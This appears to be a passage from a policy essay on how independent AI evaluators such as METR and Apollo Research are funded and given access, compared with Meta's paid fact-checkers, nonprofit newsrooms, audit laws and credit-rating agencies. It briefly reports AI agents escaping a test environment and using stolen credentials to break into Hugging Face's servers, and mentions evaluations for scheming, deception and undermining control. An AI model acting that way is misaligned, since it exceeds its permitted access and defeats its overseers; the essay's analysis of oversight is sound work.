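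METR also restricts what its staff can say outside their reports. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. METR tells staff not to use private information when commenting on AI companies. A researcher who knows that a company's public statement is misleading may therefore be unable to correct it, while an outsider who only suspects this can speak freely.

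### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works temporarily inside a developer and can see how the company trains, tests and uses its models. METR tried this on a small scale in 2026. One of its researchers spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, a project that an Anthropic employee had suggested. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI.

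Interest in embedding grew after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In September, Anthropic and Sam Altman promised employee-level access.

Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable if publication would help an attacker, but an evaluator needs a deadline so that the company can't delay a report by fixing the problems slowly.

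In November OpenAI chose four groups for its first "embedded assessments" (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them, and whether OpenAI would notice (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). In a six-week pilot, the research group Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

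METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI will let METR set its own priorities within that run, according to the company's announcement, which Mowshowitz quoted. The fourth group, Goodfire, analyzes the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused.

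Critics say this isn't employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees properly and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

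OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Those are fair points about a pilot, and Slack also contains personal and commercial information unrelated to safety. But evaluators often learn what to look for from casual remarks, and employees are less likely to make them if OpenAI will hear about the conversation.

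The rules for publishing what employees say are also complicated. Suppose an OpenAI researcher tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo establishes it independently, for example from test records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

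This protects OpenAI from rumors and mistakes. It also lets the company keep a true statement out of the report by refusing to confirm it, although readers will learn that it refused to confirm something. Apollo's terms are better than those of the Frontier Risk Report in another respect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

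It is hard to tell why a company really wants something removed, because unfavorable facts about unreleased models are usually confidential too. Someone outside both organizations could read the disputed passages and decide. That would be better than leaving Apollo to argue with a company it hopes will invite it back.

The pilots are also short. Six people working for four months is two person-years of work, which is a lot for Apollo but little compared with what OpenAI's own staff will do in that time. When the pilots end, OpenAI can reduce scrutiny without removing anyone, by choosing not to arrange another.

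### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators depend on employees at the companies they evaluate who are willing to explain things to them. On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

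OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear company policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it didn't publish the specific reasons.

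The three dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She said it had given her access for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

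In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI may have dismissed Korbak for telling METR something that the company considered confidential. If so, his account and OpenAI's could describe the same event and differ only on whether he did anything wrong. OpenAI may also have had other reasons that it hasn't made public. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies.

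The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside evaluators much less access. OpenAI hasn't ended the work, since METR was among the groups it chose in November. The access it offered then was narrower than Altman had promised in September, but there is no evidence that the dismissals caused this.

Even if all three dismissals were justified, they could still make employees more cautious. An engineer who isn't sure what the rules allow may answer only the exact question an evaluator asks, and leave out the detail that would have led to a better question. Clear written rules would help both sides. OpenAI could list the kinds of information employees may share with evaluators, name someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases, and promise not to punish anyone who follows the rules.

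### Apollo Research charges for its work

Apollo Research generally asks clients to pay a fair market price for its evaluations. In January 2026 it announced that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. It also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives four rules for this work. Apollo won't accept payment that depends on the outcome. It won't take separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It keeps anyone with a financial interest in an organization out of that organization's evaluation. It turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

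The second rule stops a developer from disguising a reward as a research grant or becoming a part-owner. The third deals with employees' shares, although it could leave Apollo short of staff if many of its experts had worked for the same developer. The rules are sensible, and anyone who hires Apollo can read them in advance.

Paying an evaluator the same amount whatever it finds doesn't remove the temptation to please a client who might return. Suppose a developer pays Apollo $2 million for an evaluation, and the chance that it hires Apollo again at the same price is 90% after a mild report but only 60% after a harsh one. The harsh report would reduce Apollo's expected income from the next contract from $1.8 million to $1.2 million, a difference of $600,000.

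Apollo has also done joint research with OpenAI, including tests of training methods meant to stop models from scheming. Its embedded team will now examine related questions, and the earlier research should help it work faster. But Apollo may find it awkward to report that problems remain with methods it helped to study. A rule about shares and grants doesn't cover this kind of conflict, so Apollo should at least describe the earlier research in its reports.

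### Whether developers should pay

There is a good case for charging developers. They create the need for evaluations, earn money from the models and can easily afford to pay. When METR tests a company's model for free, its donors are in effect covering part of that company's safety budget. Apollo compares evaluation with established industries in which evaluators earn fees, and hopes AI will have a similar industry. Fee income would also rise when developers released more models, whereas donations don't automatically rise with evaluators' workload.

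Charging developers would help evaluators that can't raise $71 million. Without that income, a new group with five skilled people might close when its first grant ran out, or lose its staff to a developer. Refusing developers' money also doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR took no payment for the Frontier Risk Report but still avoided some conflicts with the companies because it needed their cooperation.

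A developer can already punish an evaluator by ending cooperation. A fee would give it a second way, and the effects could be much worse. If Google stopped cooperating with METR, METR could still pay its staff to test Google's public models and investigate other companies. If Google were also paying a quarter of METR's budget, a dispute over one report could force METR to lay off people who hadn't worked on it.

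There are also few possible clients. If four large developers split the cost equally, each would supply 25% of an evaluator's income. If the evaluator accepted no more than 10% from each, it would need to find at least 60% elsewhere. A cap low enough to protect its independence would still leave it dependent mostly on donors or governments.

Developers would also mostly pay for evaluations that were useful to them. They might buy tests of new models, but not research on whether AI tools save programmers time or investigations of embarrassing incidents. OpenAI did ask METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but that doesn't mean it would pay for another investigation after an unwelcome report. With donations, METR can choose its own questions and keep working on them after a developer loses interest.

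METR therefore has little reason to start charging while its donors remain generous. An evaluator without such donors could reasonably charge if it adopted Apollo's rules and insisted on multi-year contracts, paid in advance, that the client could not cancel after a bad result. It would still face pressure when a contract was up for renewal, and would need the developer's permission to see unreleased models unless a law gave it a right of access.

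## Fact-checkers paid by Meta and newsrooms paid by foundations

Many fact-checkers have accepted the kind of money that METR refuses. Meta, then called Facebook, began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016 and started paying them in 2017. By early 2025, nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of those active worldwide, took part in its program, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end the program in the United States.

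### How Meta's program worked

The first partners were ABC News, the Associated Press, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and Snopes. In *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News*, Mosseri (2016) explained that Facebook would send them suspicious stories. If they found a story false, Facebook would label it as disputed, link to their explanation and perhaps show it lower in people's feeds. Users could still share the story, but nobody could promote it as an ad.

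Facebook paid its fact-checking partners nothing at first but offered all of them money from about June 2017, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The partnership press* (2018), which draws on interviews with people at four of the six organizations involved. Press reports put the payments at about $100,000 a year per partner, but several partners said they had refused any money because it would compromise their independence. Others gladly accepted it, and one argued that Facebook should pay for the work because it was benefiting from it.

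Facebook gave the partners a list of stories ranked by popularity, but didn't explain how it measured popularity. One partner suspected that stories earning a lot of advertising revenue never appeared on the list, but couldn't prove it. Facebook also banned partners from talking about the program, so most of those interviewed insisted on anonymity.

Facebook's fact-checking partners could check only a tiny part of what it sent them. In 2017, PolitiFact's team of seven checked one or two of the about 200 flagged stories it saw each day, according to Nieman Lab's *Facebook is paying its fact-checking partners now* (2017). The partners also knew very little about the effect of their work. For most of the first two years they had only two figures, both from a leaked email, Poynter (2018) reported. A post lost 80% of its reach on average after a fact-checker rated it false, and the process took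 about three days.

In the later version of the program, which Meta still runs abroad, fact-checkers choose among six ratings, from False to True, and Meta's software applies their ratings to nearly identical posts (Meta's *How fact-checking works*). Meta wrote the definitions of the ratings, but it doesn't change the ratings fact-checkers give, according to Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*. Meta also decides how far to reduce a post's audience. Fact-checkers can't remove posts or rate what politicians say.

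The fact-checkers therefore reached their verdicts independently, but Meta controlled what they could judge and what happened afterward. Their conflict of interest was still milder than that of an AI evaluator who takes a developer's money, because they judged posts by Meta's users rather than Meta itself, and the company had no obvious reason to want a particular hoax rated true.

### The end of the American program

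Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in a video on January 7, 2025 that Meta would replace fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write the corrections. He said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they created. The decision affected contracts with 10 American organizations, according to *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025).

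Zuckerberg also spoke of censorship. Neil Brown, president of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, replied that fact-checkers had never censored anything and that "Meta always held the cards". A mistaken rating could still deprive a post of most of its audience, so Zuckerberg had a reasonable complaint about errors. But Meta had designed that penalty and could have reduced it without ending the contracts.

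Zuckerberg made the announcement less than two weeks before Donald Trump, who had threatened to send him to prison, returned to office. When a reporter asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats, Trump said, "Probably, yeah." *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* argues that Meta used the decision to win favor with right-wing politicians. The timing makes this plausible, though Zuckerberg may also have believed what he said about free expression.

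His motive made little practical difference to the fact-checkers. Meta ended every American contract at once, so no organization could have kept its contract by doing more careful work. Meta began testing Community Notes in March, and three weeks later it published the first notes and closed the American program. The partners had about three months to replace the money.

### How much fact-checkers depend on Meta

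The International Fact-Checking Network, which is part of Poynter, certifies fact-checkers and surveys them every year. Its survey for 2024 covered 141 organizations in 67 countries (Poynter, 2025). The network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) covers 141 organizations in 71 countries, more than three-quarters of the network's members, though only 137 answered most of the questions about money.

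| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in Meta's program | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| Average share of revenue from Meta | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share of revenue from TikTok's program | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Average share of revenue from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| Cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |

The apparent fall in Meta's share may be misleading, because the 2025 averages for all revenue sources add up to 128%. They would add up to 100% if each covered every organization, so each average probably excludes organizations that left that line of the form blank.

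The network also asked members of Meta's program what share of their revenue came from Meta, which is a better measure of dependence. Of the 85 organizations that answered, 21.2% chose the 76–100% range, 16.5% chose 51–75% and 29.4% chose 26–50%. The average is about 49%, using the middle of each range and leaving out those who weren't sure. Just over half of the organizations took part in the program, so Meta's average share across all of them would be about 28%.

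The Duke Reporters' Lab described the 2024 figure of about 45% as an average for organizations in the program. If that is right, the 45% should be compared with roughly 49%, and organizations still in the program depended on Meta about as much as before. The drop to 34.3% could come largely from a change in which organizations the average includes.

Losing Meta's funding would seriously hurt many fact-checking organizations. In 2025, 57% of organizations got at least half of their revenue from a single source, whether Meta, a foundation or another funder. When asked about their finances, 22.6% described them as sustainable, 67.2% said they were vulnerable and 8.8% said they were in crisis, which the survey defined as an immediate emergency such as trouble paying staff.

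Audiences grew at 62% of the organizations and shrank at only 14%. But 96% put none of their fact-checks behind a paywall, so extra readers brought in little or no money directly. The AI Incident Database had the same problem when user growth raised its hosting costs.

### Closures, layoffs and cuts in American aid

The survey can't show how many fact-checkers closed, because closed organizations don't respond to it. The Duke Reporters' Lab counts closures separately. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 10 projects started and more than 30 stopped in 2025, the first year in which closures outnumbered openings by three to one. The total number of projects fell from 464 at the end of 2024 to 441 a year later, and to 437 by June 1, 2026.

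That is a loss of about 5% in 2025, much less than the crisis described in the survey might suggest. There were only about 180 projects at the end of 2016. But the census counts a project as active whether it has one employee or 30, so layoffs don't change its count, and 54 organizations in the survey had cut full-time staff.

Logically Facts, based in Ireland, is the clearest case of a closure linked to Meta. It stopped publishing after losing its revenue from both Meta and TikTok. The *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column ended because one writer left, even though it had run for almost 20 years at a large institution. Glenn Kessler took a buyout in July 2025, and the paper didn't replace him.

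The end of Meta's American contracts was probably not the main cause of the closures, because American projects did not suffer much more than others. The number in the United States fell from 65 to 61, or 6%, and Ryan found that Africa, Asia, Europe and South America, where Meta was still paying fact-checkers, also each lost a handful.

Many foreign organizations lost American government money instead. In early 2025 the Trump administration began dismantling USAID, the agency that distributed most American foreign aid, including grants to news organizations. The International Fact-Checking Network says this reduced media funding, especially in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. It doesn't report how many fact-checkers lost these grants or how much money they lost.

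The layoffs also had several causes. Only 25 organizations said they had lost a funding agreement or partnership with a technology platform in 2025. Even if all 25 cut staff, at least 29 others cut staff without reporting such a loss. Some of these may have kept a contract that paid less than before, and others may have expected Meta to leave. The published figures don't separate these possibilities from the loss of aid.

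The survey figures do hint that grants fell too. Suppose an organization received $90,000 from Meta, $90,000 in grants and $20,000 from other sources. If Meta's payment fell to $60,000 and nothing else changed, grants would rise from 45% of its income to 53%. In the survey, the average share from grants rose by less than one percentage point, as one would expect if some organizations lost both kinds of money. This is weak evidence because of the problem with the averages.

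Meta's decision therefore directly and seriously damaged a few organizations and left many more worried about their future. It can't explain most of the worldwide decline by itself.

### The program outside the United States

Meta still pays fact-checkers abroad, but it has signaled that it wants to stop in much of Latin America. On September 9, 2026, it began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in the region, but not in Brazil. The public can't see the notes during the test, and Meta said fact-checking would continue unchanged until it ends. Once Meta is confident in the system, it plans to begin "transitioning" its fact-checking program, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). Meta gave no date, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

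The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, had warned against treating notes as a replacement for fact-checking. It also advised caution in countries with severe polarization, long conflicts or organized disinformation. In response to Meta's announcement, the International Fact-Checking Network said that several of the 16 countries fit that description, and gave Nicaragua and Venezuela as examples. Meta ignored the board's advice without any penalty, although it hadn't yet ended any contracts.

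Engadget reported that Meta calls the American version of Community Notes a success. About 1.4 million people contribute to it, and by Meta's count they write twice as many notes a day as fact-checkers used to write checks. But the notes are mostly on different posts from the ones fact-checkers review. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* examined Instagram posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had checked since April 2025. Only 3% had a corrective note, compared with 20.5% on X, which invented the system. AFP takes part in Meta's fact-checking program in other countries, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the count doesn't depend on AFP's opinion of the notes.

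Volunteers may be good at adding context to posts that many of them see and care about, but they are not obliged to check the posts a professional would consider most harmful.

### Where nonprofit newsrooms get their money

Nonprofit newsrooms get most of their income from foundations and individual donors, and rarely depend on the companies they investigate. The latest annual member survey by the Institute for Nonprofit News (INN) covers 412 newsrooms that publish mainly online. Together they took in more than $750 million in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to INN's *Nonprofit news outlets faced headwinds in 2025* (2026). Part of the increase came from new members. The median newsroom had revenue of $525,000, slightly less than in 2024.

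Holcomb (2026), in *Revenue & Expenses*, divides the total as follows:

| Source | Share of all revenue |
|---|---|
| Foundations | 48% |
| Individual donors | 33% |
| Earned income, such as advertising, sponsorship, subscriptions and events | 17% |
| Other charitable income | 2% |

Major donors gave 64% of the money from individuals, an average of $32,000 each. Foundations and major donors together supplied about 69% of all revenue, and smaller donors supplied about 12%.

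A typical newsroom had five major donors and 317 small ones, whose average gift was $110. Replacing one major donor would take about 290 small donors, nearly as many as the newsroom already had. An AI tracker with a few hundred enthusiastic readers could probably cover its web hosting with small donations, and perhaps some research, but not a salaried team.

Newsrooms have become somewhat less dependent on any one kind of income. In 2025, 49% had at least four kinds, compared with 38% in 2022. But raising money from many sources is expensive. Members spent 16% of their budgets on it in 2025, up from 10% in 2019, and an evaluator with a small staff might have to take time away from testing to do it.

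Foundation funding is also vulnerable to politics. More than a third of the newsrooms reported a drop in charitable income that they blamed on the political climate. Newsrooms are unlikely to be able to support themselves financially soon. The Wyncote Foundation concluded that philanthropists would probably have to support them for an extended time, Poynter (2026) reported.

### The Markup's merger

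The Markup was a nonprofit newsroom that investigated technology companies, often by collecting its own data. It began publishing in 2020 with a $20 million gift from Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. In 2022 it tested the websites of 100 leading American hospitals and found that 33 were sending data to Facebook through a hidden tracker. Its reporters didn't need Facebook's permission because they could open the websites and see what data their own browsers sent.

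In 2024 The Markup joined CalMatters, a larger nonprofit newsroom that covers California's government, but kept its own name and website. A merger like this can spread the cost of management, fundraising and legal advice over more reporters. It also makes the work less likely to end when one founder or executive leaves.

But merging doesn't create new income, so the combined organization still has to persuade donors to pay for both kinds of work. It may also gradually favor the host's subjects. California is a good match for The Markup because so many technology companies are based there. An AI evaluator that joined a university or a think tank might fit less well, and its host might value new papers more than repeated updates to the same table. Before joining, the evaluator should settle with its host who decides what it publishes.

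### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Funding doesn't protect a watchdog if the company it monitors can block its work. The Ad Observatory, a project at New York University, studied political advertising on Facebook. Thousands of volunteers installed its browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and the reasons Facebook gave for showing them. This let researchers see how advertisers had targeted their ads, which Facebook's public library of political ads didn't fully reveal.

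Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020. In August 2021 it disabled the personal accounts of the project's leading researchers, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, and cut off their access to its ad library's data feed and to CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts. The university could keep paying them, but they had lost much of the data they needed. Other researchers and journalists who relied on the project for data also lost access.

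Facebook said it was protecting the privacy of people who had never installed the extension or agreed to take part. It said the extension collected information about them, such as usernames and links to profiles. It also cited its obligations under a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. That order followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic's app had gathered data about millions of users' friends for a political consultancy, so Facebook had good reason to worry about outsiders collecting data in the name of research.

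The researchers replied that the other "people" were advertisers, who had chosen to show their names to the public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. Samuel Levine, the acting head of the commission's consumer protection bureau, then wrote to Zuckerberg that the order didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook conceded that the order hadn't required it to disable the accounts.

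Facebook's general concern was legitimate, but it was a weak justification in this case. If Facebook had been worried only about usernames, it could have asked for an independent check of the code and a promise to delete anything unnecessary. Facebook did offer researchers its own data on the targeting of political ads, but relying on that data would have let the company decide what they could study.

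### AlgorithmWatch and the threat of a lawsuit

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, had a similar dispute over Instagram, which Facebook also owned. About 1,500 volunteers installed its browser add-on, which recorded the posts in their feeds. In 2020 the group reported that pictures showing bare skin were more likely than others to appear in these feeds. Facebook called the research flawed.

At a meeting in May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Facebook's terms of service, which forbid automated data collection. Facebook also argued that the project might violate European privacy law because the add-on collected data about people who hadn't agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that its volunteers had chosen to share what Instagram showed them, and that it deleted personal details it didn't need. But AlgorithmWatch took Facebook's remarks about a "more formal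 engagement" as a threat to sue, and in July it ended the project and deleted the data. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

AlgorithmWatch had grants and partners at established newspapers, but it didn't have enough money to risk a long court case against one of the world's richest companies, even if it might have won. No court ruled on the dispute. Because the group deleted its data, other researchers can't reanalyze it to check whether Facebook's criticism of the findings was right.

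Fact-checkers face legal pressure too. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 20.4% of respondents had dealt with legal action over their journalism in 2025, up from 16.4% the year before. The network runs a fund to help members defend themselves. AI evaluators could set up a similar shared fund, which would cost much less than each keeping its own reserve.

### How far the comparison goes for AI evaluators

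Meta's program shows that voluntary payments can stop even when the payer isn't the one being judged. The company's political interests changed, and the fact-checkers' careful work didn't protect them. AI developers have also made promises to politicians. OpenAI tied its agreements with outside assessors to the White House Accord, so a future administration that disliked safety testing could remove one of the reasons for renewing those agreements.

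Before signing, an evaluator can reduce this risk by asking for a notice period long enough to find other money. Three months was very little notice for organizations that had relied on Meta for half their revenue. Meta closed Papers with Code later that year without warning its users.

The disputes over browser extensions also matter for anyone who studies chatbots through their users. Volunteers could donate their chatbot conversations so that researchers could look for dangerous advice, but those conversations might contain a friend's medical history or a colleague's email address. A developer could then make the same objection Facebook made. Researchers would be in a stronger position if they removed such details on the volunteer's own computer and had an outside expert publish a review of the code before the project began.

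AI evaluators have one advantage over the people who studied Facebook, because a developer can't take back an open-weight model once evaluators have downloaded it. To test other public models, evaluators usually need an account, which the developer could close, as Facebook closed Edelson's. Independent researchers have asked for legal protection against this, but most still depend on the companies' goodwill.

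Journalists are much harder to shut out. If a company refuses to speak to a reporter, the reporter can still talk to former employees and use court files, lobbying records and leaked documents. Fact-checkers learned the effect of their own ratings from a leaked email. AI watchdogs can use these methods to find out whether a company skipped a safety test or broke a promise. A donor-funded newsroom may be better at this than a technical evaluator with a confidentiality agreement.

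A newsroom can publish what it already knows without a company's consent, but an evaluator can't use a leaked memo in place of an experiment. To find out whether an unreleased model will help someone make a biological weapon, or behaves differently when nothing suggests it is being monitored, an evaluator has to run the model many times under controlled conditions. That normally requires the developer's consent, which is why METR, despite its donations, agreed to let companies withdraw from its Frontier Risk Report without public notice.

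## Audit laws and pooled funds for paying evaluators

METR had to bargain for access to unreleased models because no law gave it a right to see them. Four American schemes from 2026 could strengthen evaluators' position. Illinois will require yearly audits, California and Connecticut will approve evaluators that companies may use, and six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. But the Illinois law and the White House accord both follow the issuer-pays arrangement, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

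### What the 2026 rules require

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the strictest of the four. From January 1, 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The rule covers companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

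The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

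These audits are narrower than the tests METR and Apollo Research run. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reporting. Each company writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The auditor doesn't have to test a model, and it is unclear whether "materials" would include one. The Act provides no arbitrator for disputes over access. The state attorney general can sue a company that skips its audit, but the penalty is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, which may be less than a thorough audit costs.

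California's SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, doesn't require any company to be audited or to hire an IVO. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An IVO may charge the companies it assesses "reasonable market rates", again with no link between pay and results, and must report each year on relevant changes in its funding. Designation doesn't give an IVO a right of access. At the same time, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law that creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported.

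Connecticut may approve up to five organizations to assess AI products against safety standards set by the state in a pilot program, and a public policy institute will evaluate the program, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, describes the program as voluntary, so a company would presumably have to agree to the assessment, its price and the access it involves.

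Companies may still want these voluntary assessments because they could help in court. In California, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. Connecticut offers verified companies something similar. This should bring IVOs some business, but a company preparing for a lawsuit has a strong reason to look for a lenient IVO.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In December they agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). A company that misses the December 31 deadline breaks no law,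 but it would risk angering the White House.

| | Must the company have an audit? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | What can the evaluator see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The company | The company | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit, under the company's security rules |
| California SB 813 | No | The company, if it wants one | The company may, at market rates | Whatever the company agrees to show |
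| Connecticut pilot | No | Presumably the company, from up to five approved organizations | Presumably the company | Whatever the company agrees to show |
| White House accord | Only by its own promise | The company | The company | Whatever the contract allows |

The federal FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an IVO licensed through the Commerce Department. Illinois would let a company follow a federal law instead of the state's, but only if the federal law required equivalent independent audits. A federal law that overrode the state's without requiring audits could end them before many evaluators had earned anything from them.

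### Why issuer-pays failed in credit ratings

The term issuer-pays comes from the bond market, where the company issuing a security pays an agency to rate how likely investors are to get their money back. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and wanted the top rating, AAA, for them. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that couldn't get an AAA from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on the ratings, and the value of the securities collapsed when the housing market did.

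Shopping around can distort ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 10% chance of giving a bad security an AAA by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, a bank that can approach all three and publish only the best rating has a 27% chance of getting an AAA (1 − 0.9³). The agency that most often errs in the bank's favor also wins the most business, so the others have a reason to become more lenient. An AI developer could do much the same by asking several auditors how they would approach the work and hiring the most lenient one.

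Issuer-pays was one cause of the bad ratings. Another was that the agencies' models badly underestimated how many borrowers might default at once, a mistake that an agency paid by investors could also have made. Issuer-pays has proved hard to replace. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to new securities of this kind, but the final law called for a study first, and no such board exists.

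An auditor can also be lenient with a client to protect other income from that client. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. Arena, which sells evaluations to developers it ranks, has a similar conflict. Kalkar and colleagues would bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate. Such a ban would barely affect METR but could greatly affect a consultancy such as Accenture.

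### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that auditors behave differently under other arrangements comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules.

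For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians then repeated some of the measurements to check them. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% did. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met a limit. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, which is modest relative to the usual differences between plants, but the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

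The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Repeating the measurements might have been enough, even if plants had kept choosing their own auditors. This matters for AI because some of these changes are much easier to copy than others. A state could quickly start assigning auditors by lottery, but to repeat an evaluation it would need a second team with the same access to the same version of the model.

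Accuracy is also harder to reward in AI evaluation than in pollution auditing, where a second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the readings. Competent AI evaluators can disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, just as the two experts in MIT's incident study often disagreed about severity. Repeat checks would work best for results that another team can reproduce, such as a model's score on a hacking test.

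### How a pooled fund would work

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund so that companies would neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly. A law would require companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee would depend on how much work a company's models were likely to create, including how many model families it had, how much it changed them and how complex the assessments were. A sliding scale would keep fees proportionate for smaller firms. A public body would approve the fees and the fund's budget. There is a precedent in the United States, where drug companies have paid fees toward the government's review of their products since 1992.

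The money would go to a fund administrator that neither companies nor evaluators helped to govern. The administrator would be part of the designation body, which decides which evaluators are qualified, but would have its own governance. It would collect the fees, assign the work and pay for it. It wouldn't need to see the findings, so it would be harder for it to favor evaluators whose findings were welcome.

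To win an assignment, a qualified evaluator would submit a plan stating the question, the methods and the evidence it would need. A committee would first reject plans that were technically weak or insecure, and only then compare prices. If several good plans remained, the committee could rotate the work among the evaluators or hold a competition. The company could object if an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it couldn't choose the replacement.

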